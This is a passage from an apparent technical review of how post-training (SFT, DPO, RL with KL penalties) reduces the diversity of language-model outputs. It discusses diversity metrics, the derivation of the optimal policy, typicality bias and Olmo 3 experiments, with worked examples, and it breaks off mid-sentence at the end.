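Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of all 20 models, but its utility (2.81) was lower than GPT-4o's, so its answers must have been poor. Of its answers, 67.4% were new, and these carried at least 67.4% of the weight because new answers tend to come early in a sample, where the weights are largest. Their average quality was therefore at most about 2.81/0.674 = 4.2 out of 10. Gemma 2 2B had slightly less variety but the highest utility.

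The choice of patience can change which model has the higher utility. A model that repeats one answer worth 9 has a utility of 9 at a patience of 0, when only the first answer counts, but 2.0 at a patience of 0.8. A model that gives ten different answers worth 5 each has a utility of 5 at any patience. The two models are equal at a patience of about 0.44. No single patience suits everyone, since a person who wants one birthday poem has less patience than a writer collecting ideas.

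Errors in either of utility's two components also affect the result. The DeBERTa classifier labels answers as repeats, and a reward model scores quality by predicting how much people will like an answer. Zhang and colleagues converted the reward model's output to the 10-point scale by matching it to GPT-4's ratings of 2,400 answers to another benchmark.

### Counting different valid answers

Shypula and colleagues define effective semantic diversity as the number of different valid outputs divided by the total number of outputs, so the order of the outputs doesn't matter. An output is valid if it meets a quality standard, which for programs means returning a result without crashing.

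Suppose two models each write 32 programs. Model A produces 8 valid programs, each with a different behaviour, and scores 8/32 = 0.25. Model B produces 28 valid programs with 14 different behaviours, and scores 14/32 = 0.44. Model B scores higher even though some of its valid programs behave the same way and none of model A's do.

One could measure this repetition directly by dividing the number of different programs by the number of valid ones, but the result would depend on how many valid programs there are. A model that chooses among ten behaviours with equal probability would show 5.7 different behaviours on average in 8 valid programs, a ratio of 0.71. In 28 valid programs, the same model would show 9.5, and the ratio would fall to 0.34 because a larger sample contains more repeats.

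Shypula and colleagues therefore use a second formula when they look only at valid programs. It averages the distance over all pairs of programs, where the distance is 0 if the two behave alike and 1 if they don't. For the model with ten behaviours, the expected value is 0.9 for any sample size.

However, the paper's pairwise formula for "effective" diversity has a flaw when a set contains invalid programs. It gives two invalid programs a distance of 0, but a valid and an invalid program a distance of 1. Four identical valid programs score 0. If two of them are replaced with invalid programs, four of the six pairs combine a valid program with an invalid one, so the score rises to 4/6 = 0.67, although the user still has only one distinct working program. An appendix to the paper gives a different rule, in which any pair with an invalid output has a distance of 0. Under that rule, both sets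 score 0.

The table applies all the formulas to models A and B, assuming that each of model B's 14 behaviours appears in two programs:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Different valid programs, out of all 32 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Different programs, out of the valid ones | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average distance, valid pairs only | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Average distance, a valid-invalid pair counts as 1 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
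| Average distance, a valid-invalid pair counts as 0 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

The flaw doesn't affect the paper's main results. The paper's overall comparisons of programs use the first score in the table, the count out of 32. Its comparisons of valid programs use the third score, which excludes invalid programs and so has no mixed pairs.

### Three results that seem to conflict

Shypula and colleagues applied these scores to 19 models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. These include the Tulu models, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama base models. The researchers used three kinds of prompt: one without examples, one with two examples, and one that also asked the model to describe the function before writing it. With each kind, every model wrote 32 programs for each of the 108 open-ended tasks, or 3,456 programs.

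They then compared pairs of models that differed in only one respect, such as Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The table gives effect sizes (Cohen's d), the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the more heavily trained model scored higher, and a value above 0.8 or below -0.8 counts as large. "Preference-tuned" covers models trained with DPO or RL.

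| Measure | Base to post-trained | SFT to preference-tuned | SFT to RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +1.33 | +0.97 | +3.19 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +1.34 | +0.77 | +2.49 |
| Distance between embeddings | −1.53 | −1.86 | −2.29 |
| Difference in behaviour among valid programs | not given | −1.31 | −3.12 |

Compared with SFT models, preference-tuned models had less varied embeddings and more repetition among their valid programs, but higher effective semantic diversity. All these differences are statistically significant.

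Models A and B show how all three can be true. Effective semantic diversity is the share of programs that are valid multiplied by the share of valid programs that are different. This is 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.25 for model A and 0.875 × 0.50 = 0.44 for model B. It is higher for B because B's share of valid programs is 3.5 times as large, while the share of those that are different is only half as large. The embedding distance is lower for B because broken programs can differ from one another in many ways, so A's 24 broken programs would add more to its distance than B's 4.

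Which result matters depends on whether samples or reading time is more limited. A researcher who can generate only 32 samples and discards the failures gets 14 usable ideas from model B and 8 from model A. A reader who has time to study only 8 valid programs would get 8 ideas from A and about 7 from B, but collecting those programs would take about 32 samples from A and 9 from B.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is consistent but narrow. The researchers did not pair Tulu models with Llama's own chat models, because their training differs in too many ways. This left three pairs for comparing SFT with RL, all from the Tulu 3 series and each tested with three kinds of prompt. The p-value is 0.004 for every measure in the last column, the lowest this test can give with nine comparisons, so the RL model had higher effective diversity but more repetition among valid programs in all nine.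 The nine comparisons are not independent, since they involve only three pairs. The RL models had also gone through DPO first. For DPO alone, the increase in effective diversity over SFT was smaller (+0.39) and not statistically significant.

Filtering out invalid programs also changes the earlier result that preference tuning narrows the form of programs but not their content. Across all programs, syntactic diversity was 1.30 standard deviations lower in preference-tuned models than in SFT models, and lexical diversity was 0.83 lower. Among valid programs, these differences shrank to 0.32 and 0.05, neither significant, while diversity of behaviour was 1.31 lower. Preference tuning therefore made valid programs more alike in content, with no clear change in form, although RL models still wrote less varied code than DPO models.

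### Stories, essays and brainstorming

For prose, Shypula and colleagues used ten prompts each for stories, argumentative essays and brainstorming. No program can check whether a story is valid, so GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of each text and the similarity of the texts in 32 randomly chosen pairs per prompt. The researchers rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 1 and subtracted similarity from 1 to get diversity.

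They combined these ratings in two ways. The soft formula multiplies the diversity of a pair by the quality of both texts. The hard formula gives a pair 1 if its diversity and quality both exceed 0.5, and 0 otherwise. As printed, it checks the quality of only one of the two texts. The next table compares SFT models with preference-tuned ones, again in standard deviations:

| Task | Diversity, ignoring quality | Soft formula | Hard formula |
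|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −2.38 | +0.62 | +0.58 |
| Argumentative essays | −1.90 | +0.49 | +0.41 |
| Brainstorming | −1.64 | +0.15 | −0.02 |

Including quality reverses the result for stories and essays, as it did for programs. For brainstorming, neither combined score differs significantly between the two groups. This exception is important because people usually brainstorm to get different ideas.

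The soft formula also gives quality a lot of weight. Doubling the diversity of a pair doubles its score, but doubling the quality of both texts quadruples it. The raw prose scores for Tulu 3 8B, prompted without examples, show the effect:

| Tulu 3 8B | Quality | Diversity | Reported effective diversity | Quality × quality × diversity | Quality × diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
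| After RL | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Quality rose by about half while diversity fell by more than half, and the two changes almost cancel out. If the formula had counted quality only once, for example by using the pair's average quality, the SFT model would have been clearly ahead. The other Tulu models' raw scores are also roughly level between SFT and preference tuning, so they support an advantage for preference tuning less strongly than the effect sizes do. The evidence from programs is stronger because it doesn't depend on a judge's ratings or on how a formula weights them.

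### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

A fall in diversity can mean that a model stopped making varied mistakes or that its good answers became more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separated these two effects on six sets of tasks with answers that software can check. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt and computed the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, both for all outputs and for the correct ones alone.

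Suppose that post-training lowers the distance among all outputs from 0.35 to 0.20, a drop of 0.15, and the distance among correct outputs from 0.30 to 0.18, a drop of 0.12. Then 0.12/0.15 = 80% of the loss in diversity is real narrowing, because it remains when wrong answers are excluded. The other 20% comes from the removal of errors.

The share that remained among correct outputs varied widely:

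| Tasks | Share of the drop that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| IFEval: instructions with checkable rules about format | 83.4% |
| GSM8K and two other sets of maths problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP: Python problems | 38% |
| HumanEval: Python problems | under 10% |

The tasks probably explain much of this range. A rule about format leaves the content open, so many different texts can follow it, and a model that produces fewer of them has become less diverse. Correct solutions to a Python problem must all do the same job, so they can vary less. Wrong programs can fail in many ways, so removing them greatly lowers the overall diversity.

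Another measure can show a loss of diversity where embeddings show little. On HumanEval, the average distance between the syntax trees of Think's correct programs was 0.53. Karouzos and colleagues cite a distance of 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models, which suggests a much wider range of program structures. But that figure comes from MBPP, so some of the difference may be due to the different problems in the two benchmarks.

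The decomposition can measure distance among correct outputs only on prompts where a model produces at least two. Unless the averages cover the same prompts for both models, the base model's average may include mostly easy problems, and the post-trained model's average may include many harder ones. If harder problems allow more varied solutions, the comparison would understate the narrowing.

Results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, illustrate both effects. The base model was right on 56% of single attempts and Think on 93%. With 16 attempts, all the Olmo 3 models solved 94–97% of the problems at least once. Post-training therefore made the model more reliable at problems that the base model could already sometimes solve. Among correct answers, the Vendi Score was 1.7 for the base model and between 1.3 and 1.6 for the post-trained ones. This difference probably understates the loss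 of diversity, because the Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of outputs, and the base model's score comes from about 8.5 correct answers per problem, compared with about 15 for the others.

Less variety also makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers instead of a single answer raises the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points, but Think's by only 0.4. Think has little room to improve, since it is already right 93% of the time. HumanEval gives a clearer comparison. Think solved 87.7% of the problems on the first attempt, while Instruct, the Olmo 3 version that answers without reasoning first, solved 81.2%. Given 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%.

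Stories have no correct answers, so the same decomposition is impossible. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Think and Instruct each beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons on story prompts, but their stories were much less varied. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity but won only about half of their comparisons. Whether the better stories are worth the lost variety depends on how many stories a reader wants.

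### Who sets the quality standard

Any measure that counts only good answers needs a standard for what is good enough. Shypula and colleagues set a low one for programs. A function that just returns its input is valid, and so is one that adds 1 to it. A model could get a perfect score with 32 trivial functions, as long as each behaved differently. They also tried a stricter rule, under which a program had to return a list of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers. Preference-tuned models still had higher effective diversity than SFT models (+1.04), but DPO models now scored significantly higher than RL models. The advantage of preference-tuned models over SFT models therefore doesn't depend on one particular rule, although the ranking of DPO and RL might.

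With ratings of taste, the threshold can easily change the order. Suppose that model E writes ten stories, all rated 7 out of 10, that share four plots. Model F writes ten stories with ten different plots, rated 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Dividing the number of different acceptable plots by ten gives these scores:

| Lowest acceptable rating | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
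| 7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 |

Given the same stories, a lenient reader would choose model F, a stricter reader would choose model E, and the strictest reader would choose F again. So few stories meet a very strict standard that one disputed rating can double the score or reduce it to zero.

Raising the quality threshold can exclude some kinds of answer more than others, because the judge may favour certain forms. The rubric that Shypula and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini for stories awards points for a hook, a conflict, rising and falling action, and a resolution. A story told as a list of memories could lose points for lacking these, even if readers enjoyed it. A strict threshold would then exclude such stories, so the count would not show what a model loses by always writing conventional plots. The rubric also awards points for originality and for avoiding clichés, so its quality score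 partly measures a kind of diversity.

A judge may also have similar preferences to the models it rates. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained partly on answers from GPT-4.1 and on preferences judged by a GPT model, and GPT-4.1-mini then rated its stories. This cannot fully explain the high win rates, because Olmo 3 Think was trained on answers from two models by other developers and did equally well. But one judge's ratings are weak evidence that people with different tastes would also prefer the narrower set of stories.

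Reporting effective diversity at several quality thresholds, with the share of answers that pass each one, would let readers apply their own standard. For prose, ratings from several judges with different tastes would also help, because a single threshold can remove an unusual story that one judge rejects and another loves.

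## Why reward training concentrates outputs

Reinforcement learning usually scores each answer separately, so a model can get as much reward for its tenth river metaphor as for its first. NoveltyBench, by contrast, gives no credit for repeated answers. Most training also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and the effect on diversity depends on how the reward and the penalty combine.

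### The distribution that training aims for

Let π_ref(y) be the probability that a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, gives answer y to a prompt. Let π(y) be the probability under the model in training and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

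KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference model assigns "river" and "thief" probabilities of 0.5 each and the trained model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model.

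The best possible distribution follows in four steps:

1. Writing out the divergence and taking −β outside the sum gives J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) − r(y)/β].
2. The last two terms in the brackets combine into −ln[π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)].
3. The products π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
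4. Substituting π* gives J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β ln Z.

Only the first term now depends on π. It is highest when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is π = π*. Z cancels when two answers A and B are compared:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If A and B start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 with β = 0.01 makes the better one exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely. With β = 0.001 the factor is about 10⁴³. The next table applies the formula to three metaphors with rewards of 0.80 for "river", 0.90 for "thief" and 0.85 for "weaver":

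| | river | thief | weaver | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.80 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 48.0% | 31.8% | 20.2% | 2.83 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 30.4% | 49.6% | 20.0% | 2.81 |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 0.01% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 1.03 |

β acts like a temperature applied to the rewards. When it is low, a difference too small for a reader to care about, or one that is only noise in the reward model, decides nearly everything.

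If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Equal rewards are common when a program scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 9% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. With β = 0.1, the optimal model is almost always correct, and it uses the common method about 90% of the time and the rare one about 10%. Changing β doesn't affect this 9-to-1 ratio.

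### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use these ratios to argue that the objective itself specifies collapse. On this view, better optimization, more computing power or better data would not prevent it, because even a perfectly trained model would match a narrow distribution.

A small simulation tested the formula with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that the higher-reward answer becomes more likely than the other when β falls below 0.25/ln 6.7 = 0.13. In the simulation, the lower-reward answer was still more likely at β = 0.15 but was less likely at 0.10.

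GX-Chen and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently flexible model can match a distribution with two peaks using either direction of the KL divergence. The penalty above is called reverse KL, and forward KL swaps the two distributions. A common rule of thumb is that reverse KL makes a model concentrate on one mode, or peak, while forward KL makes it cover them all. In their account, this rule holds for a model too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks.

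In reward training, a forward KL penalty also changes the target, making the optimum β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)). Here Λ is a constant, higher than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the three metaphors at β = 0.01, the optimum is 91.4% "thief", 4.8% "river" and 3.8% "weaver", an effective number of 1.4. In this example, forward KL concentrates the answers less than reverse KL does, but still heavily. When rewards are equal, forward KL also leaves the reference model's ratios unchanged.

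The argument that reward training is "designed to collapse" is stronger when rewards are unequal than when they are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability. The 90–10 split between two correct methods doesn't meet that definition, but training didn't cause the imbalance, because it removed the wrong answers and kept the proportions of the correct ones.

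Actual training may also stop far from the optimum. In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations with a reward model. The average training reward rose from 10.94 to 14.80 with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. On NoveltyBench prompts, the number of different answers out of ten went from 4.01 to 3.96, a change much smaller than the standard error of about 0.25. The mean pairwise distance between embeddings fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while EAD, a word-based score, rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The range of meanings narrowed mildly, by far less than a factor of 22,000.

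### A probability that never reaches zero

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue that a KL penalty rules out mode collapse because every possible action keeps a nonzero probability. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them, and both objectives include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus.

The KL penalty prevents collapse only if collapse means that some answers become impossible. An exponential is never zero, so any answer the reference model could give remains possible under π*, but a few answers can still take nearly all the probability. At β = 0.01 in the table, "river" has a probability of about 1 in 13,000, so a user who asked for 100 metaphors would have a 0.75% chance of seeing it. Sampling with a top-p of 0.9 would remove it completely.

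The entropy bonus helps rare answers more. If its weight is η, the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η)), which flattens the reference model's preferences. With equal rewards and η = β, reference shares of 50%, 30% and 20% become 42%, 32% and 26%. But the optimum still depends exponentially on reward, so if β and η are both 0.005, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by about 22,000.

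### When the model cannot match its target

Binary rewards, which are either 0 or 1, provide a better argument for the KL penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a model that always repeats one correct answer and a model that gives a thousand different correct answers both have an expected reward of 1, so maximising expected reward alone favours neither. With a KL penalty, the optimum approaches the "filtered model" as the penalty's weight, β, shrinks towards zero. The filtered model is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones kept in their original proportions. Of all fully correct distributions, it is the closest to the reference model.

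Every correct answer is more likely under the filtered model than under the base model. In the example with two methods, the chance of seeing the rare one at least once in ten attempts rises from 10% to 65%. Yet Dymetman cites studies in which trained models solved fewer problems than their base models when given many attempts. A model at the optimum would not show such a loss on the prompts used for training, so the trained models must not have reached the optimum.

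Dymetman's explanation is that a real network cannot represent the filtered model exactly and has to settle for an imperfect substitute. In his example, the reference model gives three correct answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones with 25% each. The table compares the filtered model with two substitutes, where the score is the objective J:

| Distribution | A | B | C | Wrong | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.01 |
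|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0% | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Varied substitute | 18.6% | 40.9% | 33.5% | 7% | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Narrow substitute | 5% | 5% | 88% | 2% | 0.858 | 0.968 |

The filtered model has the highest score in both columns. If the network can produce only the two substitutes, the varied one scores higher at β = 0.1, but the narrow one scores higher at any β below about 0.064. Below that value, avoiding a few more errors raises the score more than staying close to the reference model does.

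Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) therefore attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, and Li et al. (2026) also treat the divergence as a main cause in *The Choice of Divergence*. This seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, but their argument assumes a model that can match its target. Kruszewski and colleagues used several divergences to train a theorem-proving model towards the same filtered distribution. The versions trained with divergences close to forward KL solved the most problems at least once in 256 attempts, so the divergence does seem to matter for real networks.

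An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also shows that the path of training affects the result, as well as the optimum. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number equally if it was correctly formatted. All but one of the ordinary training runs produced a model that gave only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. According to the formula, every run should have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, whatever the value of β. The runs started from the same model but settled on different numbers, so they cannot all have reached the same optimum.

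### Expected reward without a penalty

Some developers omit the KL penalty by setting β to 0. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that without the penalty, maximizing expected reward is enough to cause collapse, even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise.

They study a simplified model with one logit per answer, which moves in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i and aᵢ its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. The log-ratio of two answers then changes at the rate

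d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each advantage is multiplied by the answer's own probability, because a model learns more often from answers that it gives more often. Suppose that two answers are correct, with probabilities of 20% and 10%, and a third is wrong. The average reward is 0.3, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.7. The more common one gets a push of 0.14 and the other only 0.07, which widens the gap and makes the next pushes even less equal. Solving the equations for this example gives:

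| Total share correct | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 2 |
| 90% | 75.1% | 14.9% | 5 |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14 |

With a small KL penalty, the optimum would have kept the ratio at 2.

This feedback occurs only when some answers earn lower rewards than others. If all answers had equal rewards, every advantage would be zero and the model's probabilities would not change. The feedback also slows as wrong answers disappear, so the final ratio depends on how long training continues.

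Collapse depends on how the optimization algorithm moves the logits, so Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they describe it as independent of the algorithm. If each logit moved by its advantage alone, without the factor pᵢ, the logits of both correct answers would rise equally and the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 2. Dymetman's observation that all fully correct distributions have the same expected reward leads to the same conclusion, since it means that the drift towards a narrow distribution comes from ordinary gradient training and not from the objective.

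A KL penalty opposes this drift, but Sinha and colleagues say it needs careful tuning. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, a policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus.

### Typicality bias

The rewards can also favour common answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who compare answers for preference training tend to choose familiar text, which it calls typicality bias. It cites psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged statements to be more truthful when they were easy to process.

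They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's log-probability measures how typical the text is. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution in the same way as a temperature of 1/γ. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, then γ = 3. For three equally useful metaphors with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of metaphors falls from 2.8 to 1.9. The typicality bias causes all of this change, because training without it would have left the three probabilities unchanged.

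To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for the correctness and overall helpfulness of each answer. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was clearly above zero for both base models, at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

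The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference in reward. With α = 0.57 and equal usefulness, an annotator would choose the more typical answer 64% of the time if its average log-probability per token were higher by 1. That difference is large because it makes each token 2.7 times as likely on average. If the difference were 0.2, the annotator would choose the more typical answer 53% of the time.

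The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, but the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Inserting α = 0.57 directly, with β = 0.1, gives γ = 6.7 and would reduce the three metaphors to an effective number of 1.2. If the bias applies to the per-token average and the answers are 100 tokens long, α must be divided by 100, so γ is only 1.06 and the effective number stays at 2.8. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that a preference for typical text exists than for any particular amount of sharpening.

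Some of that preference may reflect quality rather than bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the better-written one. Reward models may also learn to recognize the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether rewards are correlated with how probable a text is under one model compared with others. It finds such correlations for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose outputs are common in preference datasets. A reward model trained on these datasets could favour text that resembles those outputs even if people had no general preference for typical text.

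Typicality bias also can't explain narrowing when a program checks the answers, because no annotator is involved.

### Narrowing without a reward

Preference training can also fail in a way that the optimum doesn't predict. *ECHO* (2026) describes models that collapse onto a few tokens while still ranking good answers above bad ones. The cause is a shift in the network's final internal state that preferred and rejected answers share. Because the training loss compares the two, the shared shift mostly cancels out and is almost unpenalized. Across training runs, higher ranking accuracy tended to go with lower ratings from an outside judge (correlation −0.78).

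The larger gap in these explanations is supervised fine-tuning, which can reduce diversity even though it uses no reward and the formula for π* does not apply to it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work by Karouzos and colleagues as evidence that some model families lose the most diversity at this stage.

Training a model to imitate people doesn't have to narrow its outputs. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on human survey responses and measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical. Three of the models started with median collision rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate, and with enough data all four came close to it. For solutions to programming problems, they measured the similarity of syntax trees. The models' similarity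 started at between 0.74 and 1.64 times the human level, and fine-tuning moved it closer to that level whether it had started above or below.

They also prove that the gap in collision probability cannot exceed the square root of KL(target ‖ model). A model that imitates its training data closely enough must therefore have about the same diversity as the data. One possible explanation for narrowing during supervised fine-tuning is therefore that the example answers are too similar. Olmo 3 Think's example answers came from only two other models. Reinforcement learning with equal rewards would then preserve that narrowness, because its reference model has usually already been fine-tuned.

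## At which stage of training diversity is lost

When given the same prompt many times, a base model usually produces more varied output than the assistant that developers build from it. Post-training may reduce the variety by teaching the model to prefer a few answers, or it may reveal a lack of variety that the base model already had, but only in certain contexts.

Suppose that a base model responds to the metaphor prompt like a helpful assistant in 25% of its samples, and 80% of those compare time to a river. In the other 75% it writes something else, such as a poem or a list of exercises, and mentions a river only 10% of the time. Overall, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5% of its samples mention a river. If training only made the model always respond like an assistant, this share would rise to 80% without any change in the assistant-like answers. If training also raised the share among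 those answers from 80% to 95%, it would have created some of the narrowness itself.

Earlier research on creative tasks attributed the loss of diversity to preference training. Karouzos and colleagues cite O'Mahony and colleagues, who traced the loss to the reward step, and Peeperkorn and colleagues, who found that diversity in story writing dropped most steeply during direct preference optimization (DPO).

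### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models with different rewards. Every model answered prompts from 15 tasks, 16 times per prompt. The table gives the change in mean pairwise distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value, averaged over the tasks:

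| Training line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the reasoning traces and answers of two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and left out the reasoning traces. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data affects when diversity disappears. Training on data from two similar teachers narrows the model immediately, which leaves little diversity for DPO to remove.

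However, Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so the 38-point drop combines a loss of 62 points with a later gain of 24. The gain could come from the broader data or simply from a second round of training.

The averages also combine tasks that behave differently. On the four most open-ended tasks, SFT caused most of the loss in both lines:

| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
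|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca: general requests | −56 | −7 | −47 | −15 |
| WritingPrompts: stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| PRISM: values and contested topics | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| WildBench: hard requests from real users | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |

DPO's large average effect in Instruct comes from other tasks, such as predicting a program's output (−63) and summarizing CNN and Daily Mail articles (−53). Olmo 3 therefore doesn't show the steep drop at DPO that Peeperkorn and colleagues found for stories.

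Neither line used a KL penalty during RL, which could let the model drift towards its most common correct answers. Instruct's results on GSM8K are consistent with this: DPO added 21 points, then RL removed 37. Think lost almost nothing during RL, but its Vendi Score on GSM8K was only 1.3 before RL began.

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but the figure varied with the reward. Models rewarded for working code kept 88%, and those rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. On Alpaca, however, the instruction-following model kept only 55%, and a model trained with a mix of rewards kept 49%. RL can therefore narrow answers to general requests even without SFT or DPO.

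On Alpaca, the Vendi Score fell only from 2.2 for the base model to 2.0 for both Think and the mixed-reward RL-Zero model, although mean pairwise distance fell by about half in each case. This could happen if the base model's answers form a few tight groups that are far apart.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. To check the effect of this choice, they reran the base model at its recommended temperature of 1.0, with a top-p of 0.7, and its average distance rose from 0.323 to 0.368. The lower temperature had therefore reduced the base model's diversity, which made the measured loss of diversity after post-training smaller. They did not run the post-trained models at 1.0, so the size of the gap at that temperature is unknown.

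### Four measures of the same stories

The story task shows how much the result depends on the measure. The table adds a score for logical diversity, which compares sentences at the same position in two stories. The score is 0 if the sentences entail each other, 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if they mostly contradict each other.

| Model | Words (EAD) | Meaning (mean distance) | Vendi Score | Logical diversity |
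|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 1.16 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.73 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 1.13 |
| Think, final | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 1.12 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.72 | 0.28 | 3.2 | 1.02 |
| Instruct, final | 0.79 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 1.02 |

Post-training more than tripled diversity as measured by the word score, but reduced it by almost two thirds as measured by mean distance. Both changes happened mainly at SFT. The base model's low word score may partly reflect repetition within its stories, since EAD counts every repeated phrase. At its recommended settings, the base model scored 0.36, still far below the post-trained models.

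Logical diversity hardly changed in Think, but this is weak evidence that its plots remained varied. Two stories with the same plot can contradict each other if the hero is a baker in one and an astronaut in the other.

The meaning scores mostly compare how the stories begin, because they come from all-mpnet-base-v2, which has a 384-token limit, and outputs on this task averaged 704 words. A base model may also continue the prompt with something other than a story, which would add unwanted variety.

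### Switching off the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the reasoning that Think writes before each answer narrows its answers. They inserted an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer immediately. The distance between stories rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, far below the base model's 0.54. On GSM8K, the distance between answers stayed at 0.05. They conclude that the narrowness is in the model's weights and that switching off the reasoning does not restore diversity.

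Their own results for summaries contradict the word "never":

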